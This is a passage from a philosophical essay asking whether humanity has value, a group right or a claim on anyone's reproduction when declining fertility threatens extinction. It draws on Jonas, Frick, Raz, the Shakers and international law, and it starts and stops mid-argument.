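But this is a better argument for a smaller or gentler humanity than for no humanity. In the standard case, the population falls for centuries before anyone has to worry about extinction. If a few million people did little damage, they could preserve other species without humanity going extinct.

### Jonas's duty to nobody in particular

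The philosopher Hans Jonas went further than Frick and Cohen and argued that we have a duty to ensure humanity's survival. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) wrote that modern technology had made the future existence of humanity a moral question for the first time, and that the survival of the species was "more than a prudential duty of its present members". He developed the idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought the duty could not depend on the rights of future people, because they do not exist yet and can do nothing for us in return. According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), which reconstructs his argument, Jonas held that we are responsible "to the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals.

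1. Life is good in itself, and we have a responsibility towards any living thing that is vulnerable and in our power. Jonas's example is a newborn baby, whose need for care is obvious to anyone who looks.
2. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can recognise such a responsibility and act on it against their own interests.
3. Responsibility can therefore exist in the world only as long as human beings do.
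4. Our first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible, so there must continue to be human beings.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that the first step relies on an intuition, and that some people might feel no responsibility when faced with a newborn. But those people could have a responsibility and fail to notice it. The move to the fourth step is weaker than the first step. Frick's comparison with promises applies here too, since a duty to look after babies does not obviously include a duty to ensure there will always be babies and people to look after them.

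Jonas could fall back on another of his claims, that the capacity for value is itself valuable, so a world where things can matter is better than nothingness. That claim may be true, but relying on it would make his view more like Frick's, because the reason to continue humanity would then come from the value of moral beings and not from responsibility alone.

Even if Jonas is right, a couple in the standard case does not violate his duty by staying childless. He says in the same essay that his new imperative applies to public policy, not private conduct. A government would violate it if it could easily have made family life more attractive but did nothing while the population dwindled.

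### How much can humanity's value outweigh?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that nobody can give a plausible account of how humanity's own value weighs against people's welfare. He expects Frick and others to accept that survival would be better than extinction if everyone in the future would have a life barely worth living, but worse if everyone would have a life barely *not* worth living. He then imagines changing the lives from good to bad, one at a time. At some point, survival must stop being better.

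Suppose there will be 10 billion future people, each with a welfare of either +1 or −1. The table shows whether survival is better than extinction on three views. The first counts only welfare. The second adds a value for humanity, but only if total welfare is not negative. The third always counts humanity's value as 1 million units of welfare.

| Future lives | Total welfare | Welfare only | Humanity's value counts on a condition | Humanity's value is always 1 million |
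|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | +10 billion | Better | Better | Better |
| Half good, half bad | 0 | Equal | Better | Better |
| One more bad life than that | −2 | Worse | Worse | Better |
| 500,001 more bad lives | −1,000,002 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| All bad | −10 billion | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Fanciullo thinks the conditional view makes humanity's value trivial, because that value changes the verdict only when total welfare is exactly zero. Always counting humanity's value avoids this problem but requires a reason for setting it at 1 million units rather than 2 million, and he sees no principled one.

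Fanciullo also considers whether survival and extinction might be imprecisely equal in the middle of the range. In Parfit's example of imprecise equality, neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Fanciullo replies that this only moves the problem, because a future of entirely bad lives is clearly worse than extinction. Somewhere along the range there must be a first future that is worse than extinction instead of imprecisely equal to it, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary.

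His charge of triviality is less convincing. A single mark can decide whether a student gets a degree, but that doesn't make the degree worth only one mark. Humanity's value could likewise be large whenever the condition holds. Frick, unlike Fanciullo, denies that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. For him, humanity's own value is a major reason to continue, not a small addition to a huge sum of welfare. In the table, good lives can also make up for bad ones, which Frick need not accept. He may have to say that a future with too many bad lives isn't worth having even if most lives are good.

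The charge of arbitrariness applies to almost any view with more than one value. Saving a cathedral from a fire would be worth a sprained ankle but not a hundred deaths. Nobody can say exactly how many broken legs would be too many, but we don't conclude that cathedrals have no value. Counting only welfare gives a precise answer in the table, but in practice someone would have to decide exactly when a life stops being worth living, which is hardly easier. Fanciullo's argument shows that Frick's view is incomplete, and that we should distrust anyone who uses humanity's value to justify a miserable future. If people in the standard case could expect their descendants to live well, humanity's value and welfare would not conflict.

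### If humanity has to end anyway

Humanity can't last forever. The Earth will become too hot for life long before the Sun engulfs it in about five billion years, and eventually all the stars will go out. Some generation must be the last and see its projects cut short. The philosopher James Lenman, whose *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) Handfield discusses, therefore asked why it should matter, from an impartial point of view, whether this happens sooner or later. A person who dies at 20 misses the later stages of a normal life, but a species has no normal stages, so whether the present is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humanity happens to last.

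Handfield adds that an ending can be bad only if a better alternative was available. Since humanity cannot survive forever, the only alternative to extinction is later extinction. He compares a New York-sized population with a much longer-lasting one the size of Swindon, an English town. Both histories contain the same total number of equally good lives, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer one. However, most participants in a similar comparison by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues preferred the longer future.

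Handfield also doubts that it matters how long valuable objects last. Suppose a meteorite will wipe out humanity, but the paintings in Florence's Uffizi Gallery could survive for some time afterwards if one person suffered a hard kick in the shins. He doubts that the paintings' longer survival would justify the kick. Most people would probably agree, but their reason may be that nobody would be there to see the paintings. Humanity's survival is different because people can enjoy what they preserve.

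Cohen's view partly avoids Lenman's question, because it does not rank long histories above short ones. It gives people at any time a reason to keep the valuable things that exist then. A curator has a reason to protect a painting from damp this winter, even though it will crumble eventually. People in the standard case would have the same kind of reason to preserve humanity, whatever happens in five billion years. Frick's view may go further, because if humanity's value gives us a reason to want it to last, a later end seems better, other things being equal. Lenman and Handfield would say that this assumes what it needs to prove.

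Handfield does think that the last people have a strong reason to delay extinction. He divides the well-being of generation *i* into private goods, which it produces for itself, and shared goods, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects. If there are *n* generations altogether, its well-being is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Suppose private goods are worth 6 to each generation, and having successors is worth another 2. Every generation then has 8 except the last, which has 6. If the last generation has successors, it rises to 8 and the new last generation has 6. The new generation is not worse off than it would have been, because otherwise it would not have existed. It then has the same reason to have successors, as does each generation after it.

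The reasoning fails if conditions become bad enough. If private goods were worth −10 to the next generation, the present one would still gain 2 by having successors, but only by creating people with wretched lives. Handfield expects humanity to face this conflict eventually, as the universe becomes hostile to life. He thinks it would then be better, from an impartial standpoint, for humanity to end, and that this consideration would outweigh Cohen's reason to preserve it.

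In the standard case, by contrast, people could have more children, and those children could probably have good lives. Handfield assumes for the sake of argument that it is better for a population with good enough lives to exist than not. On that assumption, a better alternative is available, so he should regard the ending as bad.

Someone could reply that humanity should stop at its best. Handfield quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who observes that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last two fights. If machines do better science and write better music than people, later human achievements might similarly make humanity's history worse. But a boxer who ought to retire does not therefore have a reason to die, and most of what people value in their lives, such as friendship, is not a contest.

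### How many people would be enough?

A million people could keep humanity going, which would satisfy Frick's reason to continue. At a fertility rate of 1.4, the world's population would take about 660 years to shrink from eight billion to that size. Until then, Frick's argument gives people little reason to worry about the decline itself, provided births could return to replacement in time.

Even if a population of 150 survived, it could hardly support universities, orchestras or many kinds of work, so it might not count as flourishing. Machines could supply hospitals and food, but people would still have to play music and argue about ideas themselves to preserve these human capacities.

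Cohen's view gives more reasons to prevent the decline, because the bias he defends covers particular languages, customs and institutions as well as the species. A million people could not keep all of these alive. Someone who loved Welsh poetry or a village festival would lose it whether or not humanity survived elsewhere. But these losses happen at different times and differ in importance, so they do not form a single reason against extinction.

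### Why better successors don't settle the matter

Shiller argues that artificial beings with better lives should replace us. On Cohen's view, this would be like breaking up a statue of David to make one of Eve. The new beings might be more valuable than people, but people would still be gone. Frick's view likewise implies that creating another valuable kind of being would not preserve humanity, just as building a second cathedral does not preserve the first. If conscious AI successors had the capacities he values in humanity, they might also have final value, which would be a reason to preserve them but not to let humanity die out.

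Cohen allows replacement if the gain is large enough, so Shiller could argue that the successors' happiness would outweigh the loss. But replacing the last million people as well would add almost nothing to that happiness, so Cohen's bias would still favour keeping them.

Cohen's remark that human beings "are us" suggests a further reason to preserve humanity. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), by Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, develops it. People may save their mother from a fire before a stranger, and perhaps they may favour humanity in a similar way. The philosopher Robert Adams thought we could legitimately prefer humanity's survival to its replacement by a more excellent species.

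Critics such as Peter Singer compare favouring one's own species with racism. Pugh and colleagues look for an answer in Hurka's account of partiality, on which people may favour those with whom they share a history that has done good. A former SS soldier has no such reason to favour his old comrades. A man does have a reason to favour his wife over a perfect replica of her, because he has shared his life with his wife and not the replica. Most human beings have never met, so the reason to favour humanity in general is weaker than a man's reason to favour his wife.

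This kind of partiality could eventually include AI successors. In the standard case, they live beside people for generations, so they would share a history with us. Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters more than biology when later generations carry on our projects. This view also favours successors that developed within human culture. But becoming attached to them wouldn't remove our reason to care about humanity, just as making new friends doesn't remove our reason to care about old ones.

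Jonas's argument leaves more room for replacing humanity, because it depends on the claim that humans are the only creatures we know of that can bear responsibility. If AI successors could recognise the needs of vulnerable creatures and freely choose to meet them, responsibility would not disappear with humanity. Machines that protected animals only because their programming left them no choice would not be enough, since Jonas thought responsibility required freedom.

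### A reason to preserve is not a right to survive

Something can have final value without having rights. Feinberg's Taj Mahal, for example, can deserve careful upkeep without having a right to it. Unlike a building, humanity consists of people who have interests, but showing that humanity as a group has a right to continue requires a separate argument. Jonas's duty does not provide that argument, because he deliberately made it independent of anyone's rights.

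The difference affects what people may do to each other. A museum director can ask a passer-by to help carry paintings out of a burning gallery, and the passer-by may be wrong to refuse if there is little danger. But the director may not push him into the flames, however valuable the paintings are. Similarly, Frick's and Cohen's arguments could justify asking people to consider having children, or spending public money to make parenthood easier, but they do not show that anyone may force a person to become a parent. If everyone in the standard case ignored the value of humanity, they might be making a terrible mistake, but humanity's value alone would not give it rights that they were violating.

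## Can humanity as a group have a right to continue?

Even if no individual has a right that humanity continue, humanity as a whole might. Groups seem to have some rights that no member has alone. When Norwegians voted in 1905 to end their union with Sweden, they exercised a right of self-determination that no single Norwegian could have exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, by Peter Jones, defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, rather than one its members hold individually. A student's right to use her university's library is not a group right, even though she has it only because she belongs to the university.

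If humanity had a group right to continue, the standard case could violate it without wronging any particular person.

### "Their" right or "its" right

Jones contrasts two accounts of how a group can hold a right. In the first, the members hold the right together. Jones calls this a collective right, but other writers use that term more broadly, so "shared-interest right" is clearer. In the second, the group holds the right as a single being with its own standing, which Jones calls a corporate right.

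Joseph Raz, whose test for individual rights came up earlier, also gave the most influential account of shared-interest rights. He set three conditions.

1. Some interest of human beings justifies placing a duty on someone.
2. People have this interest because they belong to a group. What they want is some public good, and that good is what they have a right to.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

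Jones gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's wish for safe walkways would not oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all its pedestrians together might. The pedestrians would then have a right as a group that none of them has individually. They need no leader, membership list or loyalty to one another to have this right.

A corporate right requires more than that. A football club may have an interest in dropping a player who wants to stay. As a member, he shares the club's interest in winning, but only because the club has that aim. We can't explain the club's interest by adding up what its members want for themselves. The club also remains the same club after every player has left, whereas a set of pedestrians becomes a different set whenever someone moves away.

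### Eight billion small interests

Humanity's survival seems to fit Raz's conditions well. It is a public good, because one person can enjoy the prospect of later generations without leaving less for anyone else, and nobody can keep it from others. If Scheffler is right that many of our activities depend on people living after us, a great many people have an interest in humanity's survival. The lexicographer's interest in having readers was too weak to impose much of a duty on anyone, but billions of such interests together might impose a stronger one.

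Suppose a company wants to cover most of the world's farmland with server halls, poisoning the soil for centuries. The remaining land could feed everyone now alive, but not later generations. The company can pay every landowner a fair price, so it may not violate anyone's individual rights. Suppose also that abandoning the plan would reduce the owners' welfare by 1 million units in total, and that each living person's interest in keeping the land usable for later people is worth 0.01 units. One person's interest is far too small to justify stopping the company, but the interests of eight billion people add up to 80 million units, which is easily enough.

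Raz accepts that the size of a group affects whether it has a right and how strong that right is. This is a problem in a shrinking population, because the right weakens as extinction approaches. In the example, it disappears when fewer than 100 million people remain, which would take about 330 years at a fertility rate of 1.4. The last people may care much more about successors than we do, which would slow this weakening. If each person's interest rose a hundredfold, to 1 unit, the right would last until a million people were left, about 660 years from now. After that, it would still be too weak to stop the company, although the remaining people might need the land more than anyone before them.

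The political philosopher Adina Preda doubts that shared interests can produce a group right. In *Group rights and shared interests* (2013), she considers whether sharing an interest could create a new and weightier one, as the players in an orchestra create something greater than their separate sounds. But she thinks people who share an interest are more like an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which makes the note louder without creating anything new.

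Sharing an interest might instead matter only because more people benefit. Preda accepts that this can justify a duty. For example, it may be right to save many people from paralysis instead of saving one person's life. But the duty then follows from the number of people who benefit, and the right adds nothing. For Raz and his followers, rights should explain why people have duties. Preda also argues that if the members' interests did ground a right, each member could hold it individually. She concludes that a real group right requires an interest belonging to the group itself, as in the corporate account.

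Her argument casts more doubt on calling the claim a right than on the company's duty. If the company must leave the farmland alone because billions of people care about those who come later, it must do so whether or not we call their claim a right. But it would then be misleading to say that the company had violated the rights of humanity. Those who want to say so must hold that humanity is more than a large number of people.

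### Is humanity more than its members?

Advocates of corporate rights disagree about what makes a group a right-holder. Some think it must be able to make decisions. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes organisations such as the Red Cross from collections such as the people waiting at a bus stop. An organisation has offices, rules and procedures, so it can adopt a plan, respond to criticism and change its mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit add that a group must be able to form reasonably consistent beliefs and goals and act on them. In their view, to count as a person with rights, it must also be able to take on and honour obligations.

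Humanity cannot sign a contract or apologise for breaking one. The United Nations is an organisation of governments, which often disagree, and a vote in its General Assembly doesn't show what humanity believes. By French's test, humanity is much more like the people at the bus stop than the Red Cross.

A world government could supply the missing procedures, but Jones notes that we do not usually describe the rights of an institution such as a parliament as group rights, because they belong to the institution and not to the people it represents. A world government's right might likewise belong to the government and not to humanity. AI successors might also meet List and Pettit's conditions more easily than humanity does. A network of machines that formed consistent plans and kept its promises could count as a group person, while eight billion people with no common procedure would not.

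Other philosophers think a group must have interests of its own to have rights, but does not have to make decisions. Dwight Newman, who developed this view in most detail, thinks cultural groups and hockey teams can have rights, as well as corporations. He argues that a group must remain the same group when its members change, and that it has an interest in whatever makes its life as a group go better.

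Humanity seems to pass the test of identity. Everyone alive in 1800 has died, but most of us would say that the same humanity later landed on the Moon. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers often write as if humanity were a corporate being, separate from the people who make it up. Toby Ord, for instance, describes how cooperation allowed people to form "something greater than ourselves". Frick imagines each generation starting from scratch, without knowing that earlier generations had existed. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. This suggests that humanity's identity, like a nation's, depends partly on what people remember and pass on.

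But a group does not gain rights just by outlasting its members. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which can survive the death of all its current trees as long as new ones grow. A forest has no right to have its trees drop seeds. To have rights, humanity would need some good of its own that others could owe it to humanity to respect, and it is hard to say what this would be. A football club has an interest in winning because people founded it to play football, but nobody founded humanity, and it has no stated aim. Evolution has given people bodies and desires that tend to lead to children, but this tendency is not an aim that humanity has set itself, so people who use contraception are not defeating one.

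Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity's good can conflict with the good of individuals. Drastic cuts in consumption might help humanity last longer while making living people worse off, and she is unsure whether humanity's value could outweigh their suffering. This conflict doesn't show that humanity has interests of its own. It would also arise if "humanity's good" meant the good of later people, or the continued existence of something valuable, just as people may have to make sacrifices to preserve a nearby national park even though the park has no interests.

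Some antinatalists, who think it is wrong to have children, argue that humanity has no corporate right to continue. They say that the human species is not itself a human, so it has no welfare or rights and nobody can owe it anything. They add that its ending need not set back any individual's interests or violate any individual's rights. But not being a human does not by itself rule out having rights. A university is not a human either, yet many people think that someone who cheats it out of money wrongs the university and not just its present staff. The antinatalists need the further premise that a group can hold rights only if it has a welfare or can act. Humanity can't act as a group because it has no procedure for making decisions, and nobody has clearly identified a welfare that belongs to it alone. The antinatalists are therefore probably right that humanity has no corporate right to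 continue.

The legal philosopher Miodrag Jovanović offers another way to defend a corporate right. He thinks some groups have inherent value, apart from what they contribute to their members' lives, and that this value justifies giving them legal rights. He has national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups in mind, but someone who agrees with Frick that humanity has final value could extend the idea to humanity. This would give lawmakers a reason to create a legal right, but it would not show that humanity already has a moral right that people violate by staying childless.

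### Claims on outsiders and claims on members

A group's right to continue could mean either that outsiders must not destroy or displace the group, or that its own members must keep it going. A tribe asserts the first when it tells a mining company to leave its valley. If its elders forbid a young woman to marry an outsider because the tribe needs her children, they assert the second.

Shared-interest rights work well for claims against outsiders. If the company in the earlier example belonged to AI successors, people could demand that the machines leave enough land for later generations. They could do so even if each of them had been promised a comfortable life, because their shared interest concerns what happens after they die. Whether the machines count as outsiders depends on what "humanity" means. Ord would include new kinds of moral agents, so AI successors that were moral agents would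 share humanity's rights with us. Finneron-Burns would exclude them, because she thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

This right gives little protection against voluntary extinction. If the interest consists in people's concern for their successors, both the interest and the right disappear once everybody stops caring. Some philosophers think people can have interests in things they do not care about, as a smoker has an interest in giving up. Perhaps the last generation's work would be worth more if someone came after them, whether or not they minded. But they would hold the resulting right jointly, so they could all agree to waive it. Either way, Feinberg's compact would not violate any shared-interest right.

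Humanity as a whole also cannot hold a right to continue against its own members. Preda explains that if all the members jointly held a right against every member, each would hold it partly against herself, and people are usually thought to have no rights against themselves. A childless woman is part of humanity, so she would be one of the people demanding that she have a child.

A smaller group would avoid this problem. On Jones's account, any people with a common interest can form a group, so those who want humanity to continue could form one without the others. Four billion people might then claim that the other four billion owe them successors. Nobody would hold a right against herself, because everyone who had to have children would be outside the group. If each member's interest were worth 0.01 units, the total would be 40 million units, which seems far more than one person could lose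 by having an unwanted child.

That comparison exaggerates what they would gain, since one child makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives. More importantly, many small interests do not add up to a claim on someone else's body. If a patient has no claim to a stranger's kidney, he does not gain that claim because he is a famous footballer and a hundred million fans want him to live. Jones reports that many philosophers distrust Raz's account because it adds up interests in this way, when rights are supposed to protect individuals from large numbers. Anyone who keeps Raz's conditions therefore has to limit the burdens that a shared interest can impose.

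The legal philosopher Denise Réaume proposes such a limit for what she calls participatory goods, which people can enjoy only together, such as a language or a party. She thinks a linguistic minority may have a right that the majority not suppress its language, and perhaps a right to public support for it, but no right to make reluctant members speak it, because that would burden them unacceptably. Jones adds that some participatory goods lose their value if people take part unwillingly. A party is not a good one if the guests attend under threat of arrest. Similarly, many people who hope for successors would be horrified to learn that the mothers had no choice about having them.

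A corporate right could bind members more easily, because the group is a separate being to which they can owe something. A tennis club, for example, can require its members to pay fees and obey its rules. If humanity had a corporate right to continue, people could in principle owe it children. And if that right rested on an interest of humanity's own, it could survive even a unanimous decision to end humanity. Feinberg's compact would violate only this version of a group right.

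But most defenders of corporate rights would reject such a demanding right. Newman says that a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests. List and Pettit think that groups should have only rights that benefit individuals. On either view, humanity could not demand children from people whose lives would be worse for having them, at least unless the demand served other people, in which case those people's interests would justify it. A corporate right could create a duty to reproduce only if humanity's good could outweigh the good of all the humans in it.

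A right of humanity to continue is also harder to defend because nobody can resign from humanity, as they could from a tennis club whose rules they dislike. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka, who supports rights for cultural minorities, is reluctant to let such groups restrict their own members, partly because people do not choose to belong to them and cannot easily leave. If that is a good reason to limit a minority's power over its members, it applies even more strongly to humanity, which includes everyone.

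If humanity's corporate right to continue survived a unanimous decision to go extinct, there would also be nobody to claim it. On List and Pettit's view, a group's own procedures determine what it wants, so if a world assembly properly voted for extinction, humanity would have given up its right. On Newman's view, humanity might have an interest in surviving that no human being recognised. Perhaps an AI system could speak for humanity, as a lawyer speaks for a baby. A baby's lawyer knows that babies need food and affection, but the AI system would need an account of what was good for humanity apart from what was good for any present or future person.

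### The Shakers

The Shakers are a Christian group whose rule of celibacy makes extinction by non-replacement likely. They live communally and share their property. Their founder, Ann Lee, took eight followers from England to America in 1774. According to Potz's *The Shakers Timeline* (World Religions and Spirituality Project), she thought sexual desire was at the root of most evil. The group could grow only by taking in converts and orphans. It peaked at about 4,500 people in more than twenty villages in the mid-nineteenth century and has declined since.

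The Maine Secretary of State's *Maine Atlas* attributes the Shakers' decline largely to celibacy. Potz also mentions that industrial America offered people more attractive alternatives and that few orphans stayed once they turned 18. The group did not try to keep members who wanted families. The Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* reports that when a Shaker man and woman fell in love, they left with a blessing, a sack of flour, a horse and $100.

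Outsiders beat and imprisoned early Shakers and covered them in tar and feathers. A group's right to continue could forbid such persecution, although the persecution also violated each victim's own rights. But it is hard to believe that the Shakers had a claim against the couples who left, even though each departure made the group's survival a little less likely and the Shakers had spent years raising some of those who went. No one owed it to the group to stay, still less to have children for it, which would have broken the Shakers' own rule of celibacy.

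The Shakers were much better organised than humanity is. They had a central Ministry, and members signed a covenant that set out their duties to the group. If any group could have a corporate right against its members, it would be one they had joined by signing such a document. Yet in 1957, the three eldresses who led the Shakers used the group's authority to close the covenant to new members, not to keep the group going. Their successor Bertha Lindsay, then 91, told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that "membership is closed forever", and that Ann Lee had predicted the end.

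Potz calls the Shakers' refusal to admit converts "institutional suicide". If the Shakers had a corporate right to continue, the eldresses who led them either waived it or, if they had no power to waive it, wronged the group. In the second case, it is unclear who could have objected on the group's behalf.

Some Shakers objected on their own behalf. The members at Sabbathday Lake, a village in Maine, disobeyed the eldresses and took in a convert, Theodore Johnson, who revived communal worship and started a magazine. The village then stopped receiving payments from a fund that held the assets of closed Shaker villages. A shared-interest right explains the village's complaint well. Its members wanted their way of life to go on, so they could reasonably ask other Shakers not to obstruct them, and perhaps to give them a fair share of the money, but they could not ask the elderly sisters of Canterbury,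 New Hampshire, to train novices of their own.

The last Canterbury sister died in 1992, but Sabbathday Lake is still active. Brother Arnold Hadd told the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, in 2025 that nearly thirty people had joined during his 47 years there and then decided the life was not for them. April Baxter, a former member of an Episcopal convent, joined that year. WGAN's *One of the Few Remaining Shakers Dies in New Gloucester at 88* (2026) reports that a novice, Mac Imes, joined in 2026 and that Sister June Carpenter died on 3 November. The remaining members are Hadd, Baxter and Imes. Hadd believes Shakerism is the truth and that "the truth can't die", so he does not expect it to end.

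A celibate sect such as the Shakers can last for centuries by converting people born outside it. Humanity has nobody to convert, so if everyone became celibate, it would be gone in about 120 years. It could gain members from outside only if AI successors could join it, as Ord's definition would allow. If Shakerism ended, other people could still read its books and sing its songs. Human extinction would be a greater loss because it would leave no one. But the size of the loss does not show that anyone is entitled to prevent it by making other people have children.

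### Making a culture last

Governments sometimes try to preserve a culture by restricting its own members as well as outsiders. In Quebec, the mainly French-speaking province of Canada, laws have restricted which parents may send their children to English-language schools, required larger firms to operate in French and limited the use of English on shop signs. Many of these rules apply to French speakers too. Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition*, defends the aim behind such policies. He points out that besides giving existing French speakers the opportunity to use their language, the policies are meant to create new members of the community by making sure that later generations also identify as French speakers.

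This comes close to a claim that a group may require its members to reproduce it. But Taylor thinks a government may restrict only less important privileges for the sake of a culture's survival, such as choosing the language of a shop sign, and not fundamental liberties such as free speech and the right to a fair trial. The freedom not to have a child is surely at least as fundamental as free speech, since it concerns a person's own body and decades of her life. Even on Taylor's view, a government may promote humanity's survival through schools, housing and family benefits, but may not force anyone to have a child.

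The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks Taylor goes too far. He replies that a constitutional state can make it possible for a culture to reproduce itself but cannot guarantee that it will. A tradition lasts because people who grow up in it become convinced of its value, and they can be convinced only if they are free to reject it. A guarantee would take that freedom away. Habermas therefore says we should not try to preserve cultures the way conservationists preserve species. In the preface to *Multiculturalism*, which includes both essays, editor Amy Gutmann writes that constitutional democracies respect many cultural identities but "guarantee survival to none".

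Habermas's contrast between cultures and species is useful here because humanity is a species that can only be preserved in the way a culture is. A zoo can try to breed pandas without their consent, but people have to decide for themselves whether to have children. A free society can therefore make parenthood easier and explain why humanity is worth continuing, but it cannot guarantee that enough people will agree.

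K. Anthony Appiah, whose essay *Identity, Authenticity, Survival* is in the same collection, accepts that governments may pursue some collective goals but denies that the indefinite survival of a culture is one of them. He worries about the autonomy of later individuals, who may not want the identity their ancestors have chosen for them. This objection has less force against policies to keep humanity going. The children of French speakers will exist whichever language they learn, so a school law can take a choice away from them. But later people would not exist if humanity ended, and a policy that helps parents have them need not tell them how to live. The autonomy at risk here is that of the possible parents.

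Taylor could also reply that the comparison understates the need for a guarantee. People can sometimes revive a dead language from books or recordings, as they did with Hebrew, but nobody could revive humanity, except perhaps AI successors with the right biological materials. That is a good reason for a government to act earlier and spend more than it would to save a language, but it gives the government no new authority over people who still refuse to have children.

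### What international law protects

International law already gives some rights to groups. Jones notes that the UN's two human rights covenants of 1966 give all "peoples" a right of self-determination, and that its 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples says nobody may destroy their cultures. These rights protect parts of humanity from states and other people. They assume that someone outside the group might harm it.

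The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, rests on the same assumption. It defines genocide as any of several acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "as such", in whole or in part. These acts include imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Under the Convention, therefore, someone can destroy a group without killing any of its members.

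States that have joined the convention are bound to prevent and punish genocide in peace as well as war. Courts can punish rulers, officials and private individuals for it. The convention does not cover the standard case, because nobody in that case imposes anything or intends to destroy a group. People who want small families are not taking measures against their own nation, even if it disappears as a result. A government that neglects its citizens because machines do all the work may be committing a serious injustice, but its neglect is not genocide unless someone intends it to destroy them.

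Humanity is not a protected group under the Genocide Convention. Suppose a man released a virus to sterilise everyone on Earth. A prosecutor could argue that he intended to destroy every nation, since he could not end humanity without ending all of them. His lawyer could reply that he did not target any nation "as such", because he would have released the virus even if nations did not exist. No court has had to decide such a case. He would still be punished if he won the argument, because he would have committed other grave crimes.

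Article 3 of UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) says that the present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". The article does not mention killing, force or intention, so it seems to cover a decline caused by people choosing not to have children. A generation that saw humanity dying out and did nothing would not be striving to perpetuate it. Article 6 adds that scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species. If AI made people much less likely to have children, its developers would have a reason under this article to change their products, even if every user was happy with them.

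However, a declaration of this kind is not a treaty, and nobody can enforce it in court. Article 12 addresses states, international organisations, individuals and private bodies, but asks them mainly to promote the declaration's ideals through education and information. Article 3 sets out a responsibility of living people, not a right of humanity, and does not say who could complain if they ignored it. This is much closer to Jonas's duty than to a group right. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) do recognise rights, and aim to clarify how existing human rights law applies to later generations. But as Feinberg saw, a right that belongs to people who will live later does not imply a right that there be such people.

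UNESCO's member states also limited what anyone may do to keep humanity going. Article 3 requires "due respect for the dignity of the human person", and Article 2 calls for present and future generations to have full freedom of choice about their political, economic and social systems, with due regard to human rights. A government that forced women to have children could not claim to be carrying out the declaration. A government could still set up nurseries, pay for fertility treatment and ask people to think about humanity's future before deciding against a child.

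## Could anyone be obliged to have children to keep humanity going?

Even if humanity has no right to continue, there may be good reason for it to do so, because it has final value, as Frick believes, or because later people would have good lives. But somebody would have to bear and raise the children, and a reason for humanity to continue is not automatically a reason for any particular person to become a parent.

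According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation*, secular philosophical debates are mostly about when having children is wrong, and hardly ever about whether it might be a duty. In *What You're Rejecting When You're Expecting*, Hereth (2023) says the dominant view is that having children is never obligatory, but thinks this view is unstable. Hereth argues that anyone who considers having children generally permissible must also consider it generally obligatory.

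### From each to all

Suppose a mountain rescue team has thirty volunteers and a search takes six. On an ordinary night, any one of them may stay at home, but it doesn't follow that all thirty may, because an injured walker would then freeze to death. Each volunteer may stay at home only if enough others go. If childlessness is like this, people are free to have no children only while enough others have them, and in the standard case too few do.

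A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked Thomas Pogge a similar question, whether Immanuel Kant's ethics makes having children a duty. Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow, and society would die out if everyone stayed childless. Applied this way, the test would forbid far too much. It would rule out becoming a dentist, which is not wrong, because we would all starve if everyone became one. Following a suggestion of Scanlon's, Pogge (2011) answers that we should ask whether we could will that everyone be *permitted* to stay childless. He says we can, because enough other people would choose to have children without any duty to do so.

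This answer depends on a fact that the standard case removes. But people may still be permitted to stay childless in that case. That depends on whether extinction is worse than taking away everyone's freedom to do so, which Pogge's test doesn't settle.

Rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, have the same difficulty. *Future People*, Mulgan's defence of such a theory, treats the intuition that there is no general obligation to reproduce as "decisive". *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations* (Mosquera, 2022) points out that if fertility is very low, a rule that leaves people free to decide whether to have children cannot prevent extinction in the long run. Rule-consequentialists could add an exception for such times, but would then risk losing the respect for individual freedom that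 made their theory attractive.

A right to a large family raises the opposite problem. If every woman had three children, each generation would be 3 ÷ 2.1 = 1.43 times the size of the last, and eight billion people would become more than 280 billion in ten generations. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, argue that because this growth is unsustainable, a universal right to have children must be one that everyone can exercise together. The freedom to stay childless passes this test because everyone can exercise it at once. If everyone did, there would be no later generation to be deprived of it.

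Having children also differs from a mountain rescue in its timing. A search has to start immediately, but humanity's survival has no such deadline until the population is small. If everyone lived to 80, about 500 births a year would sustain 40,000 people, the highest estimate of the minimum viable population. A million people would need 12,500 births a year, and the world now has well over 100 million births a year. So for centuries, a small number of willing families could have enough children to keep humanity going. The comparison with a rescue is close only if almost nobody is willing to have children, or once so few people remain that most of them would need to.

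### Arguments for a duty

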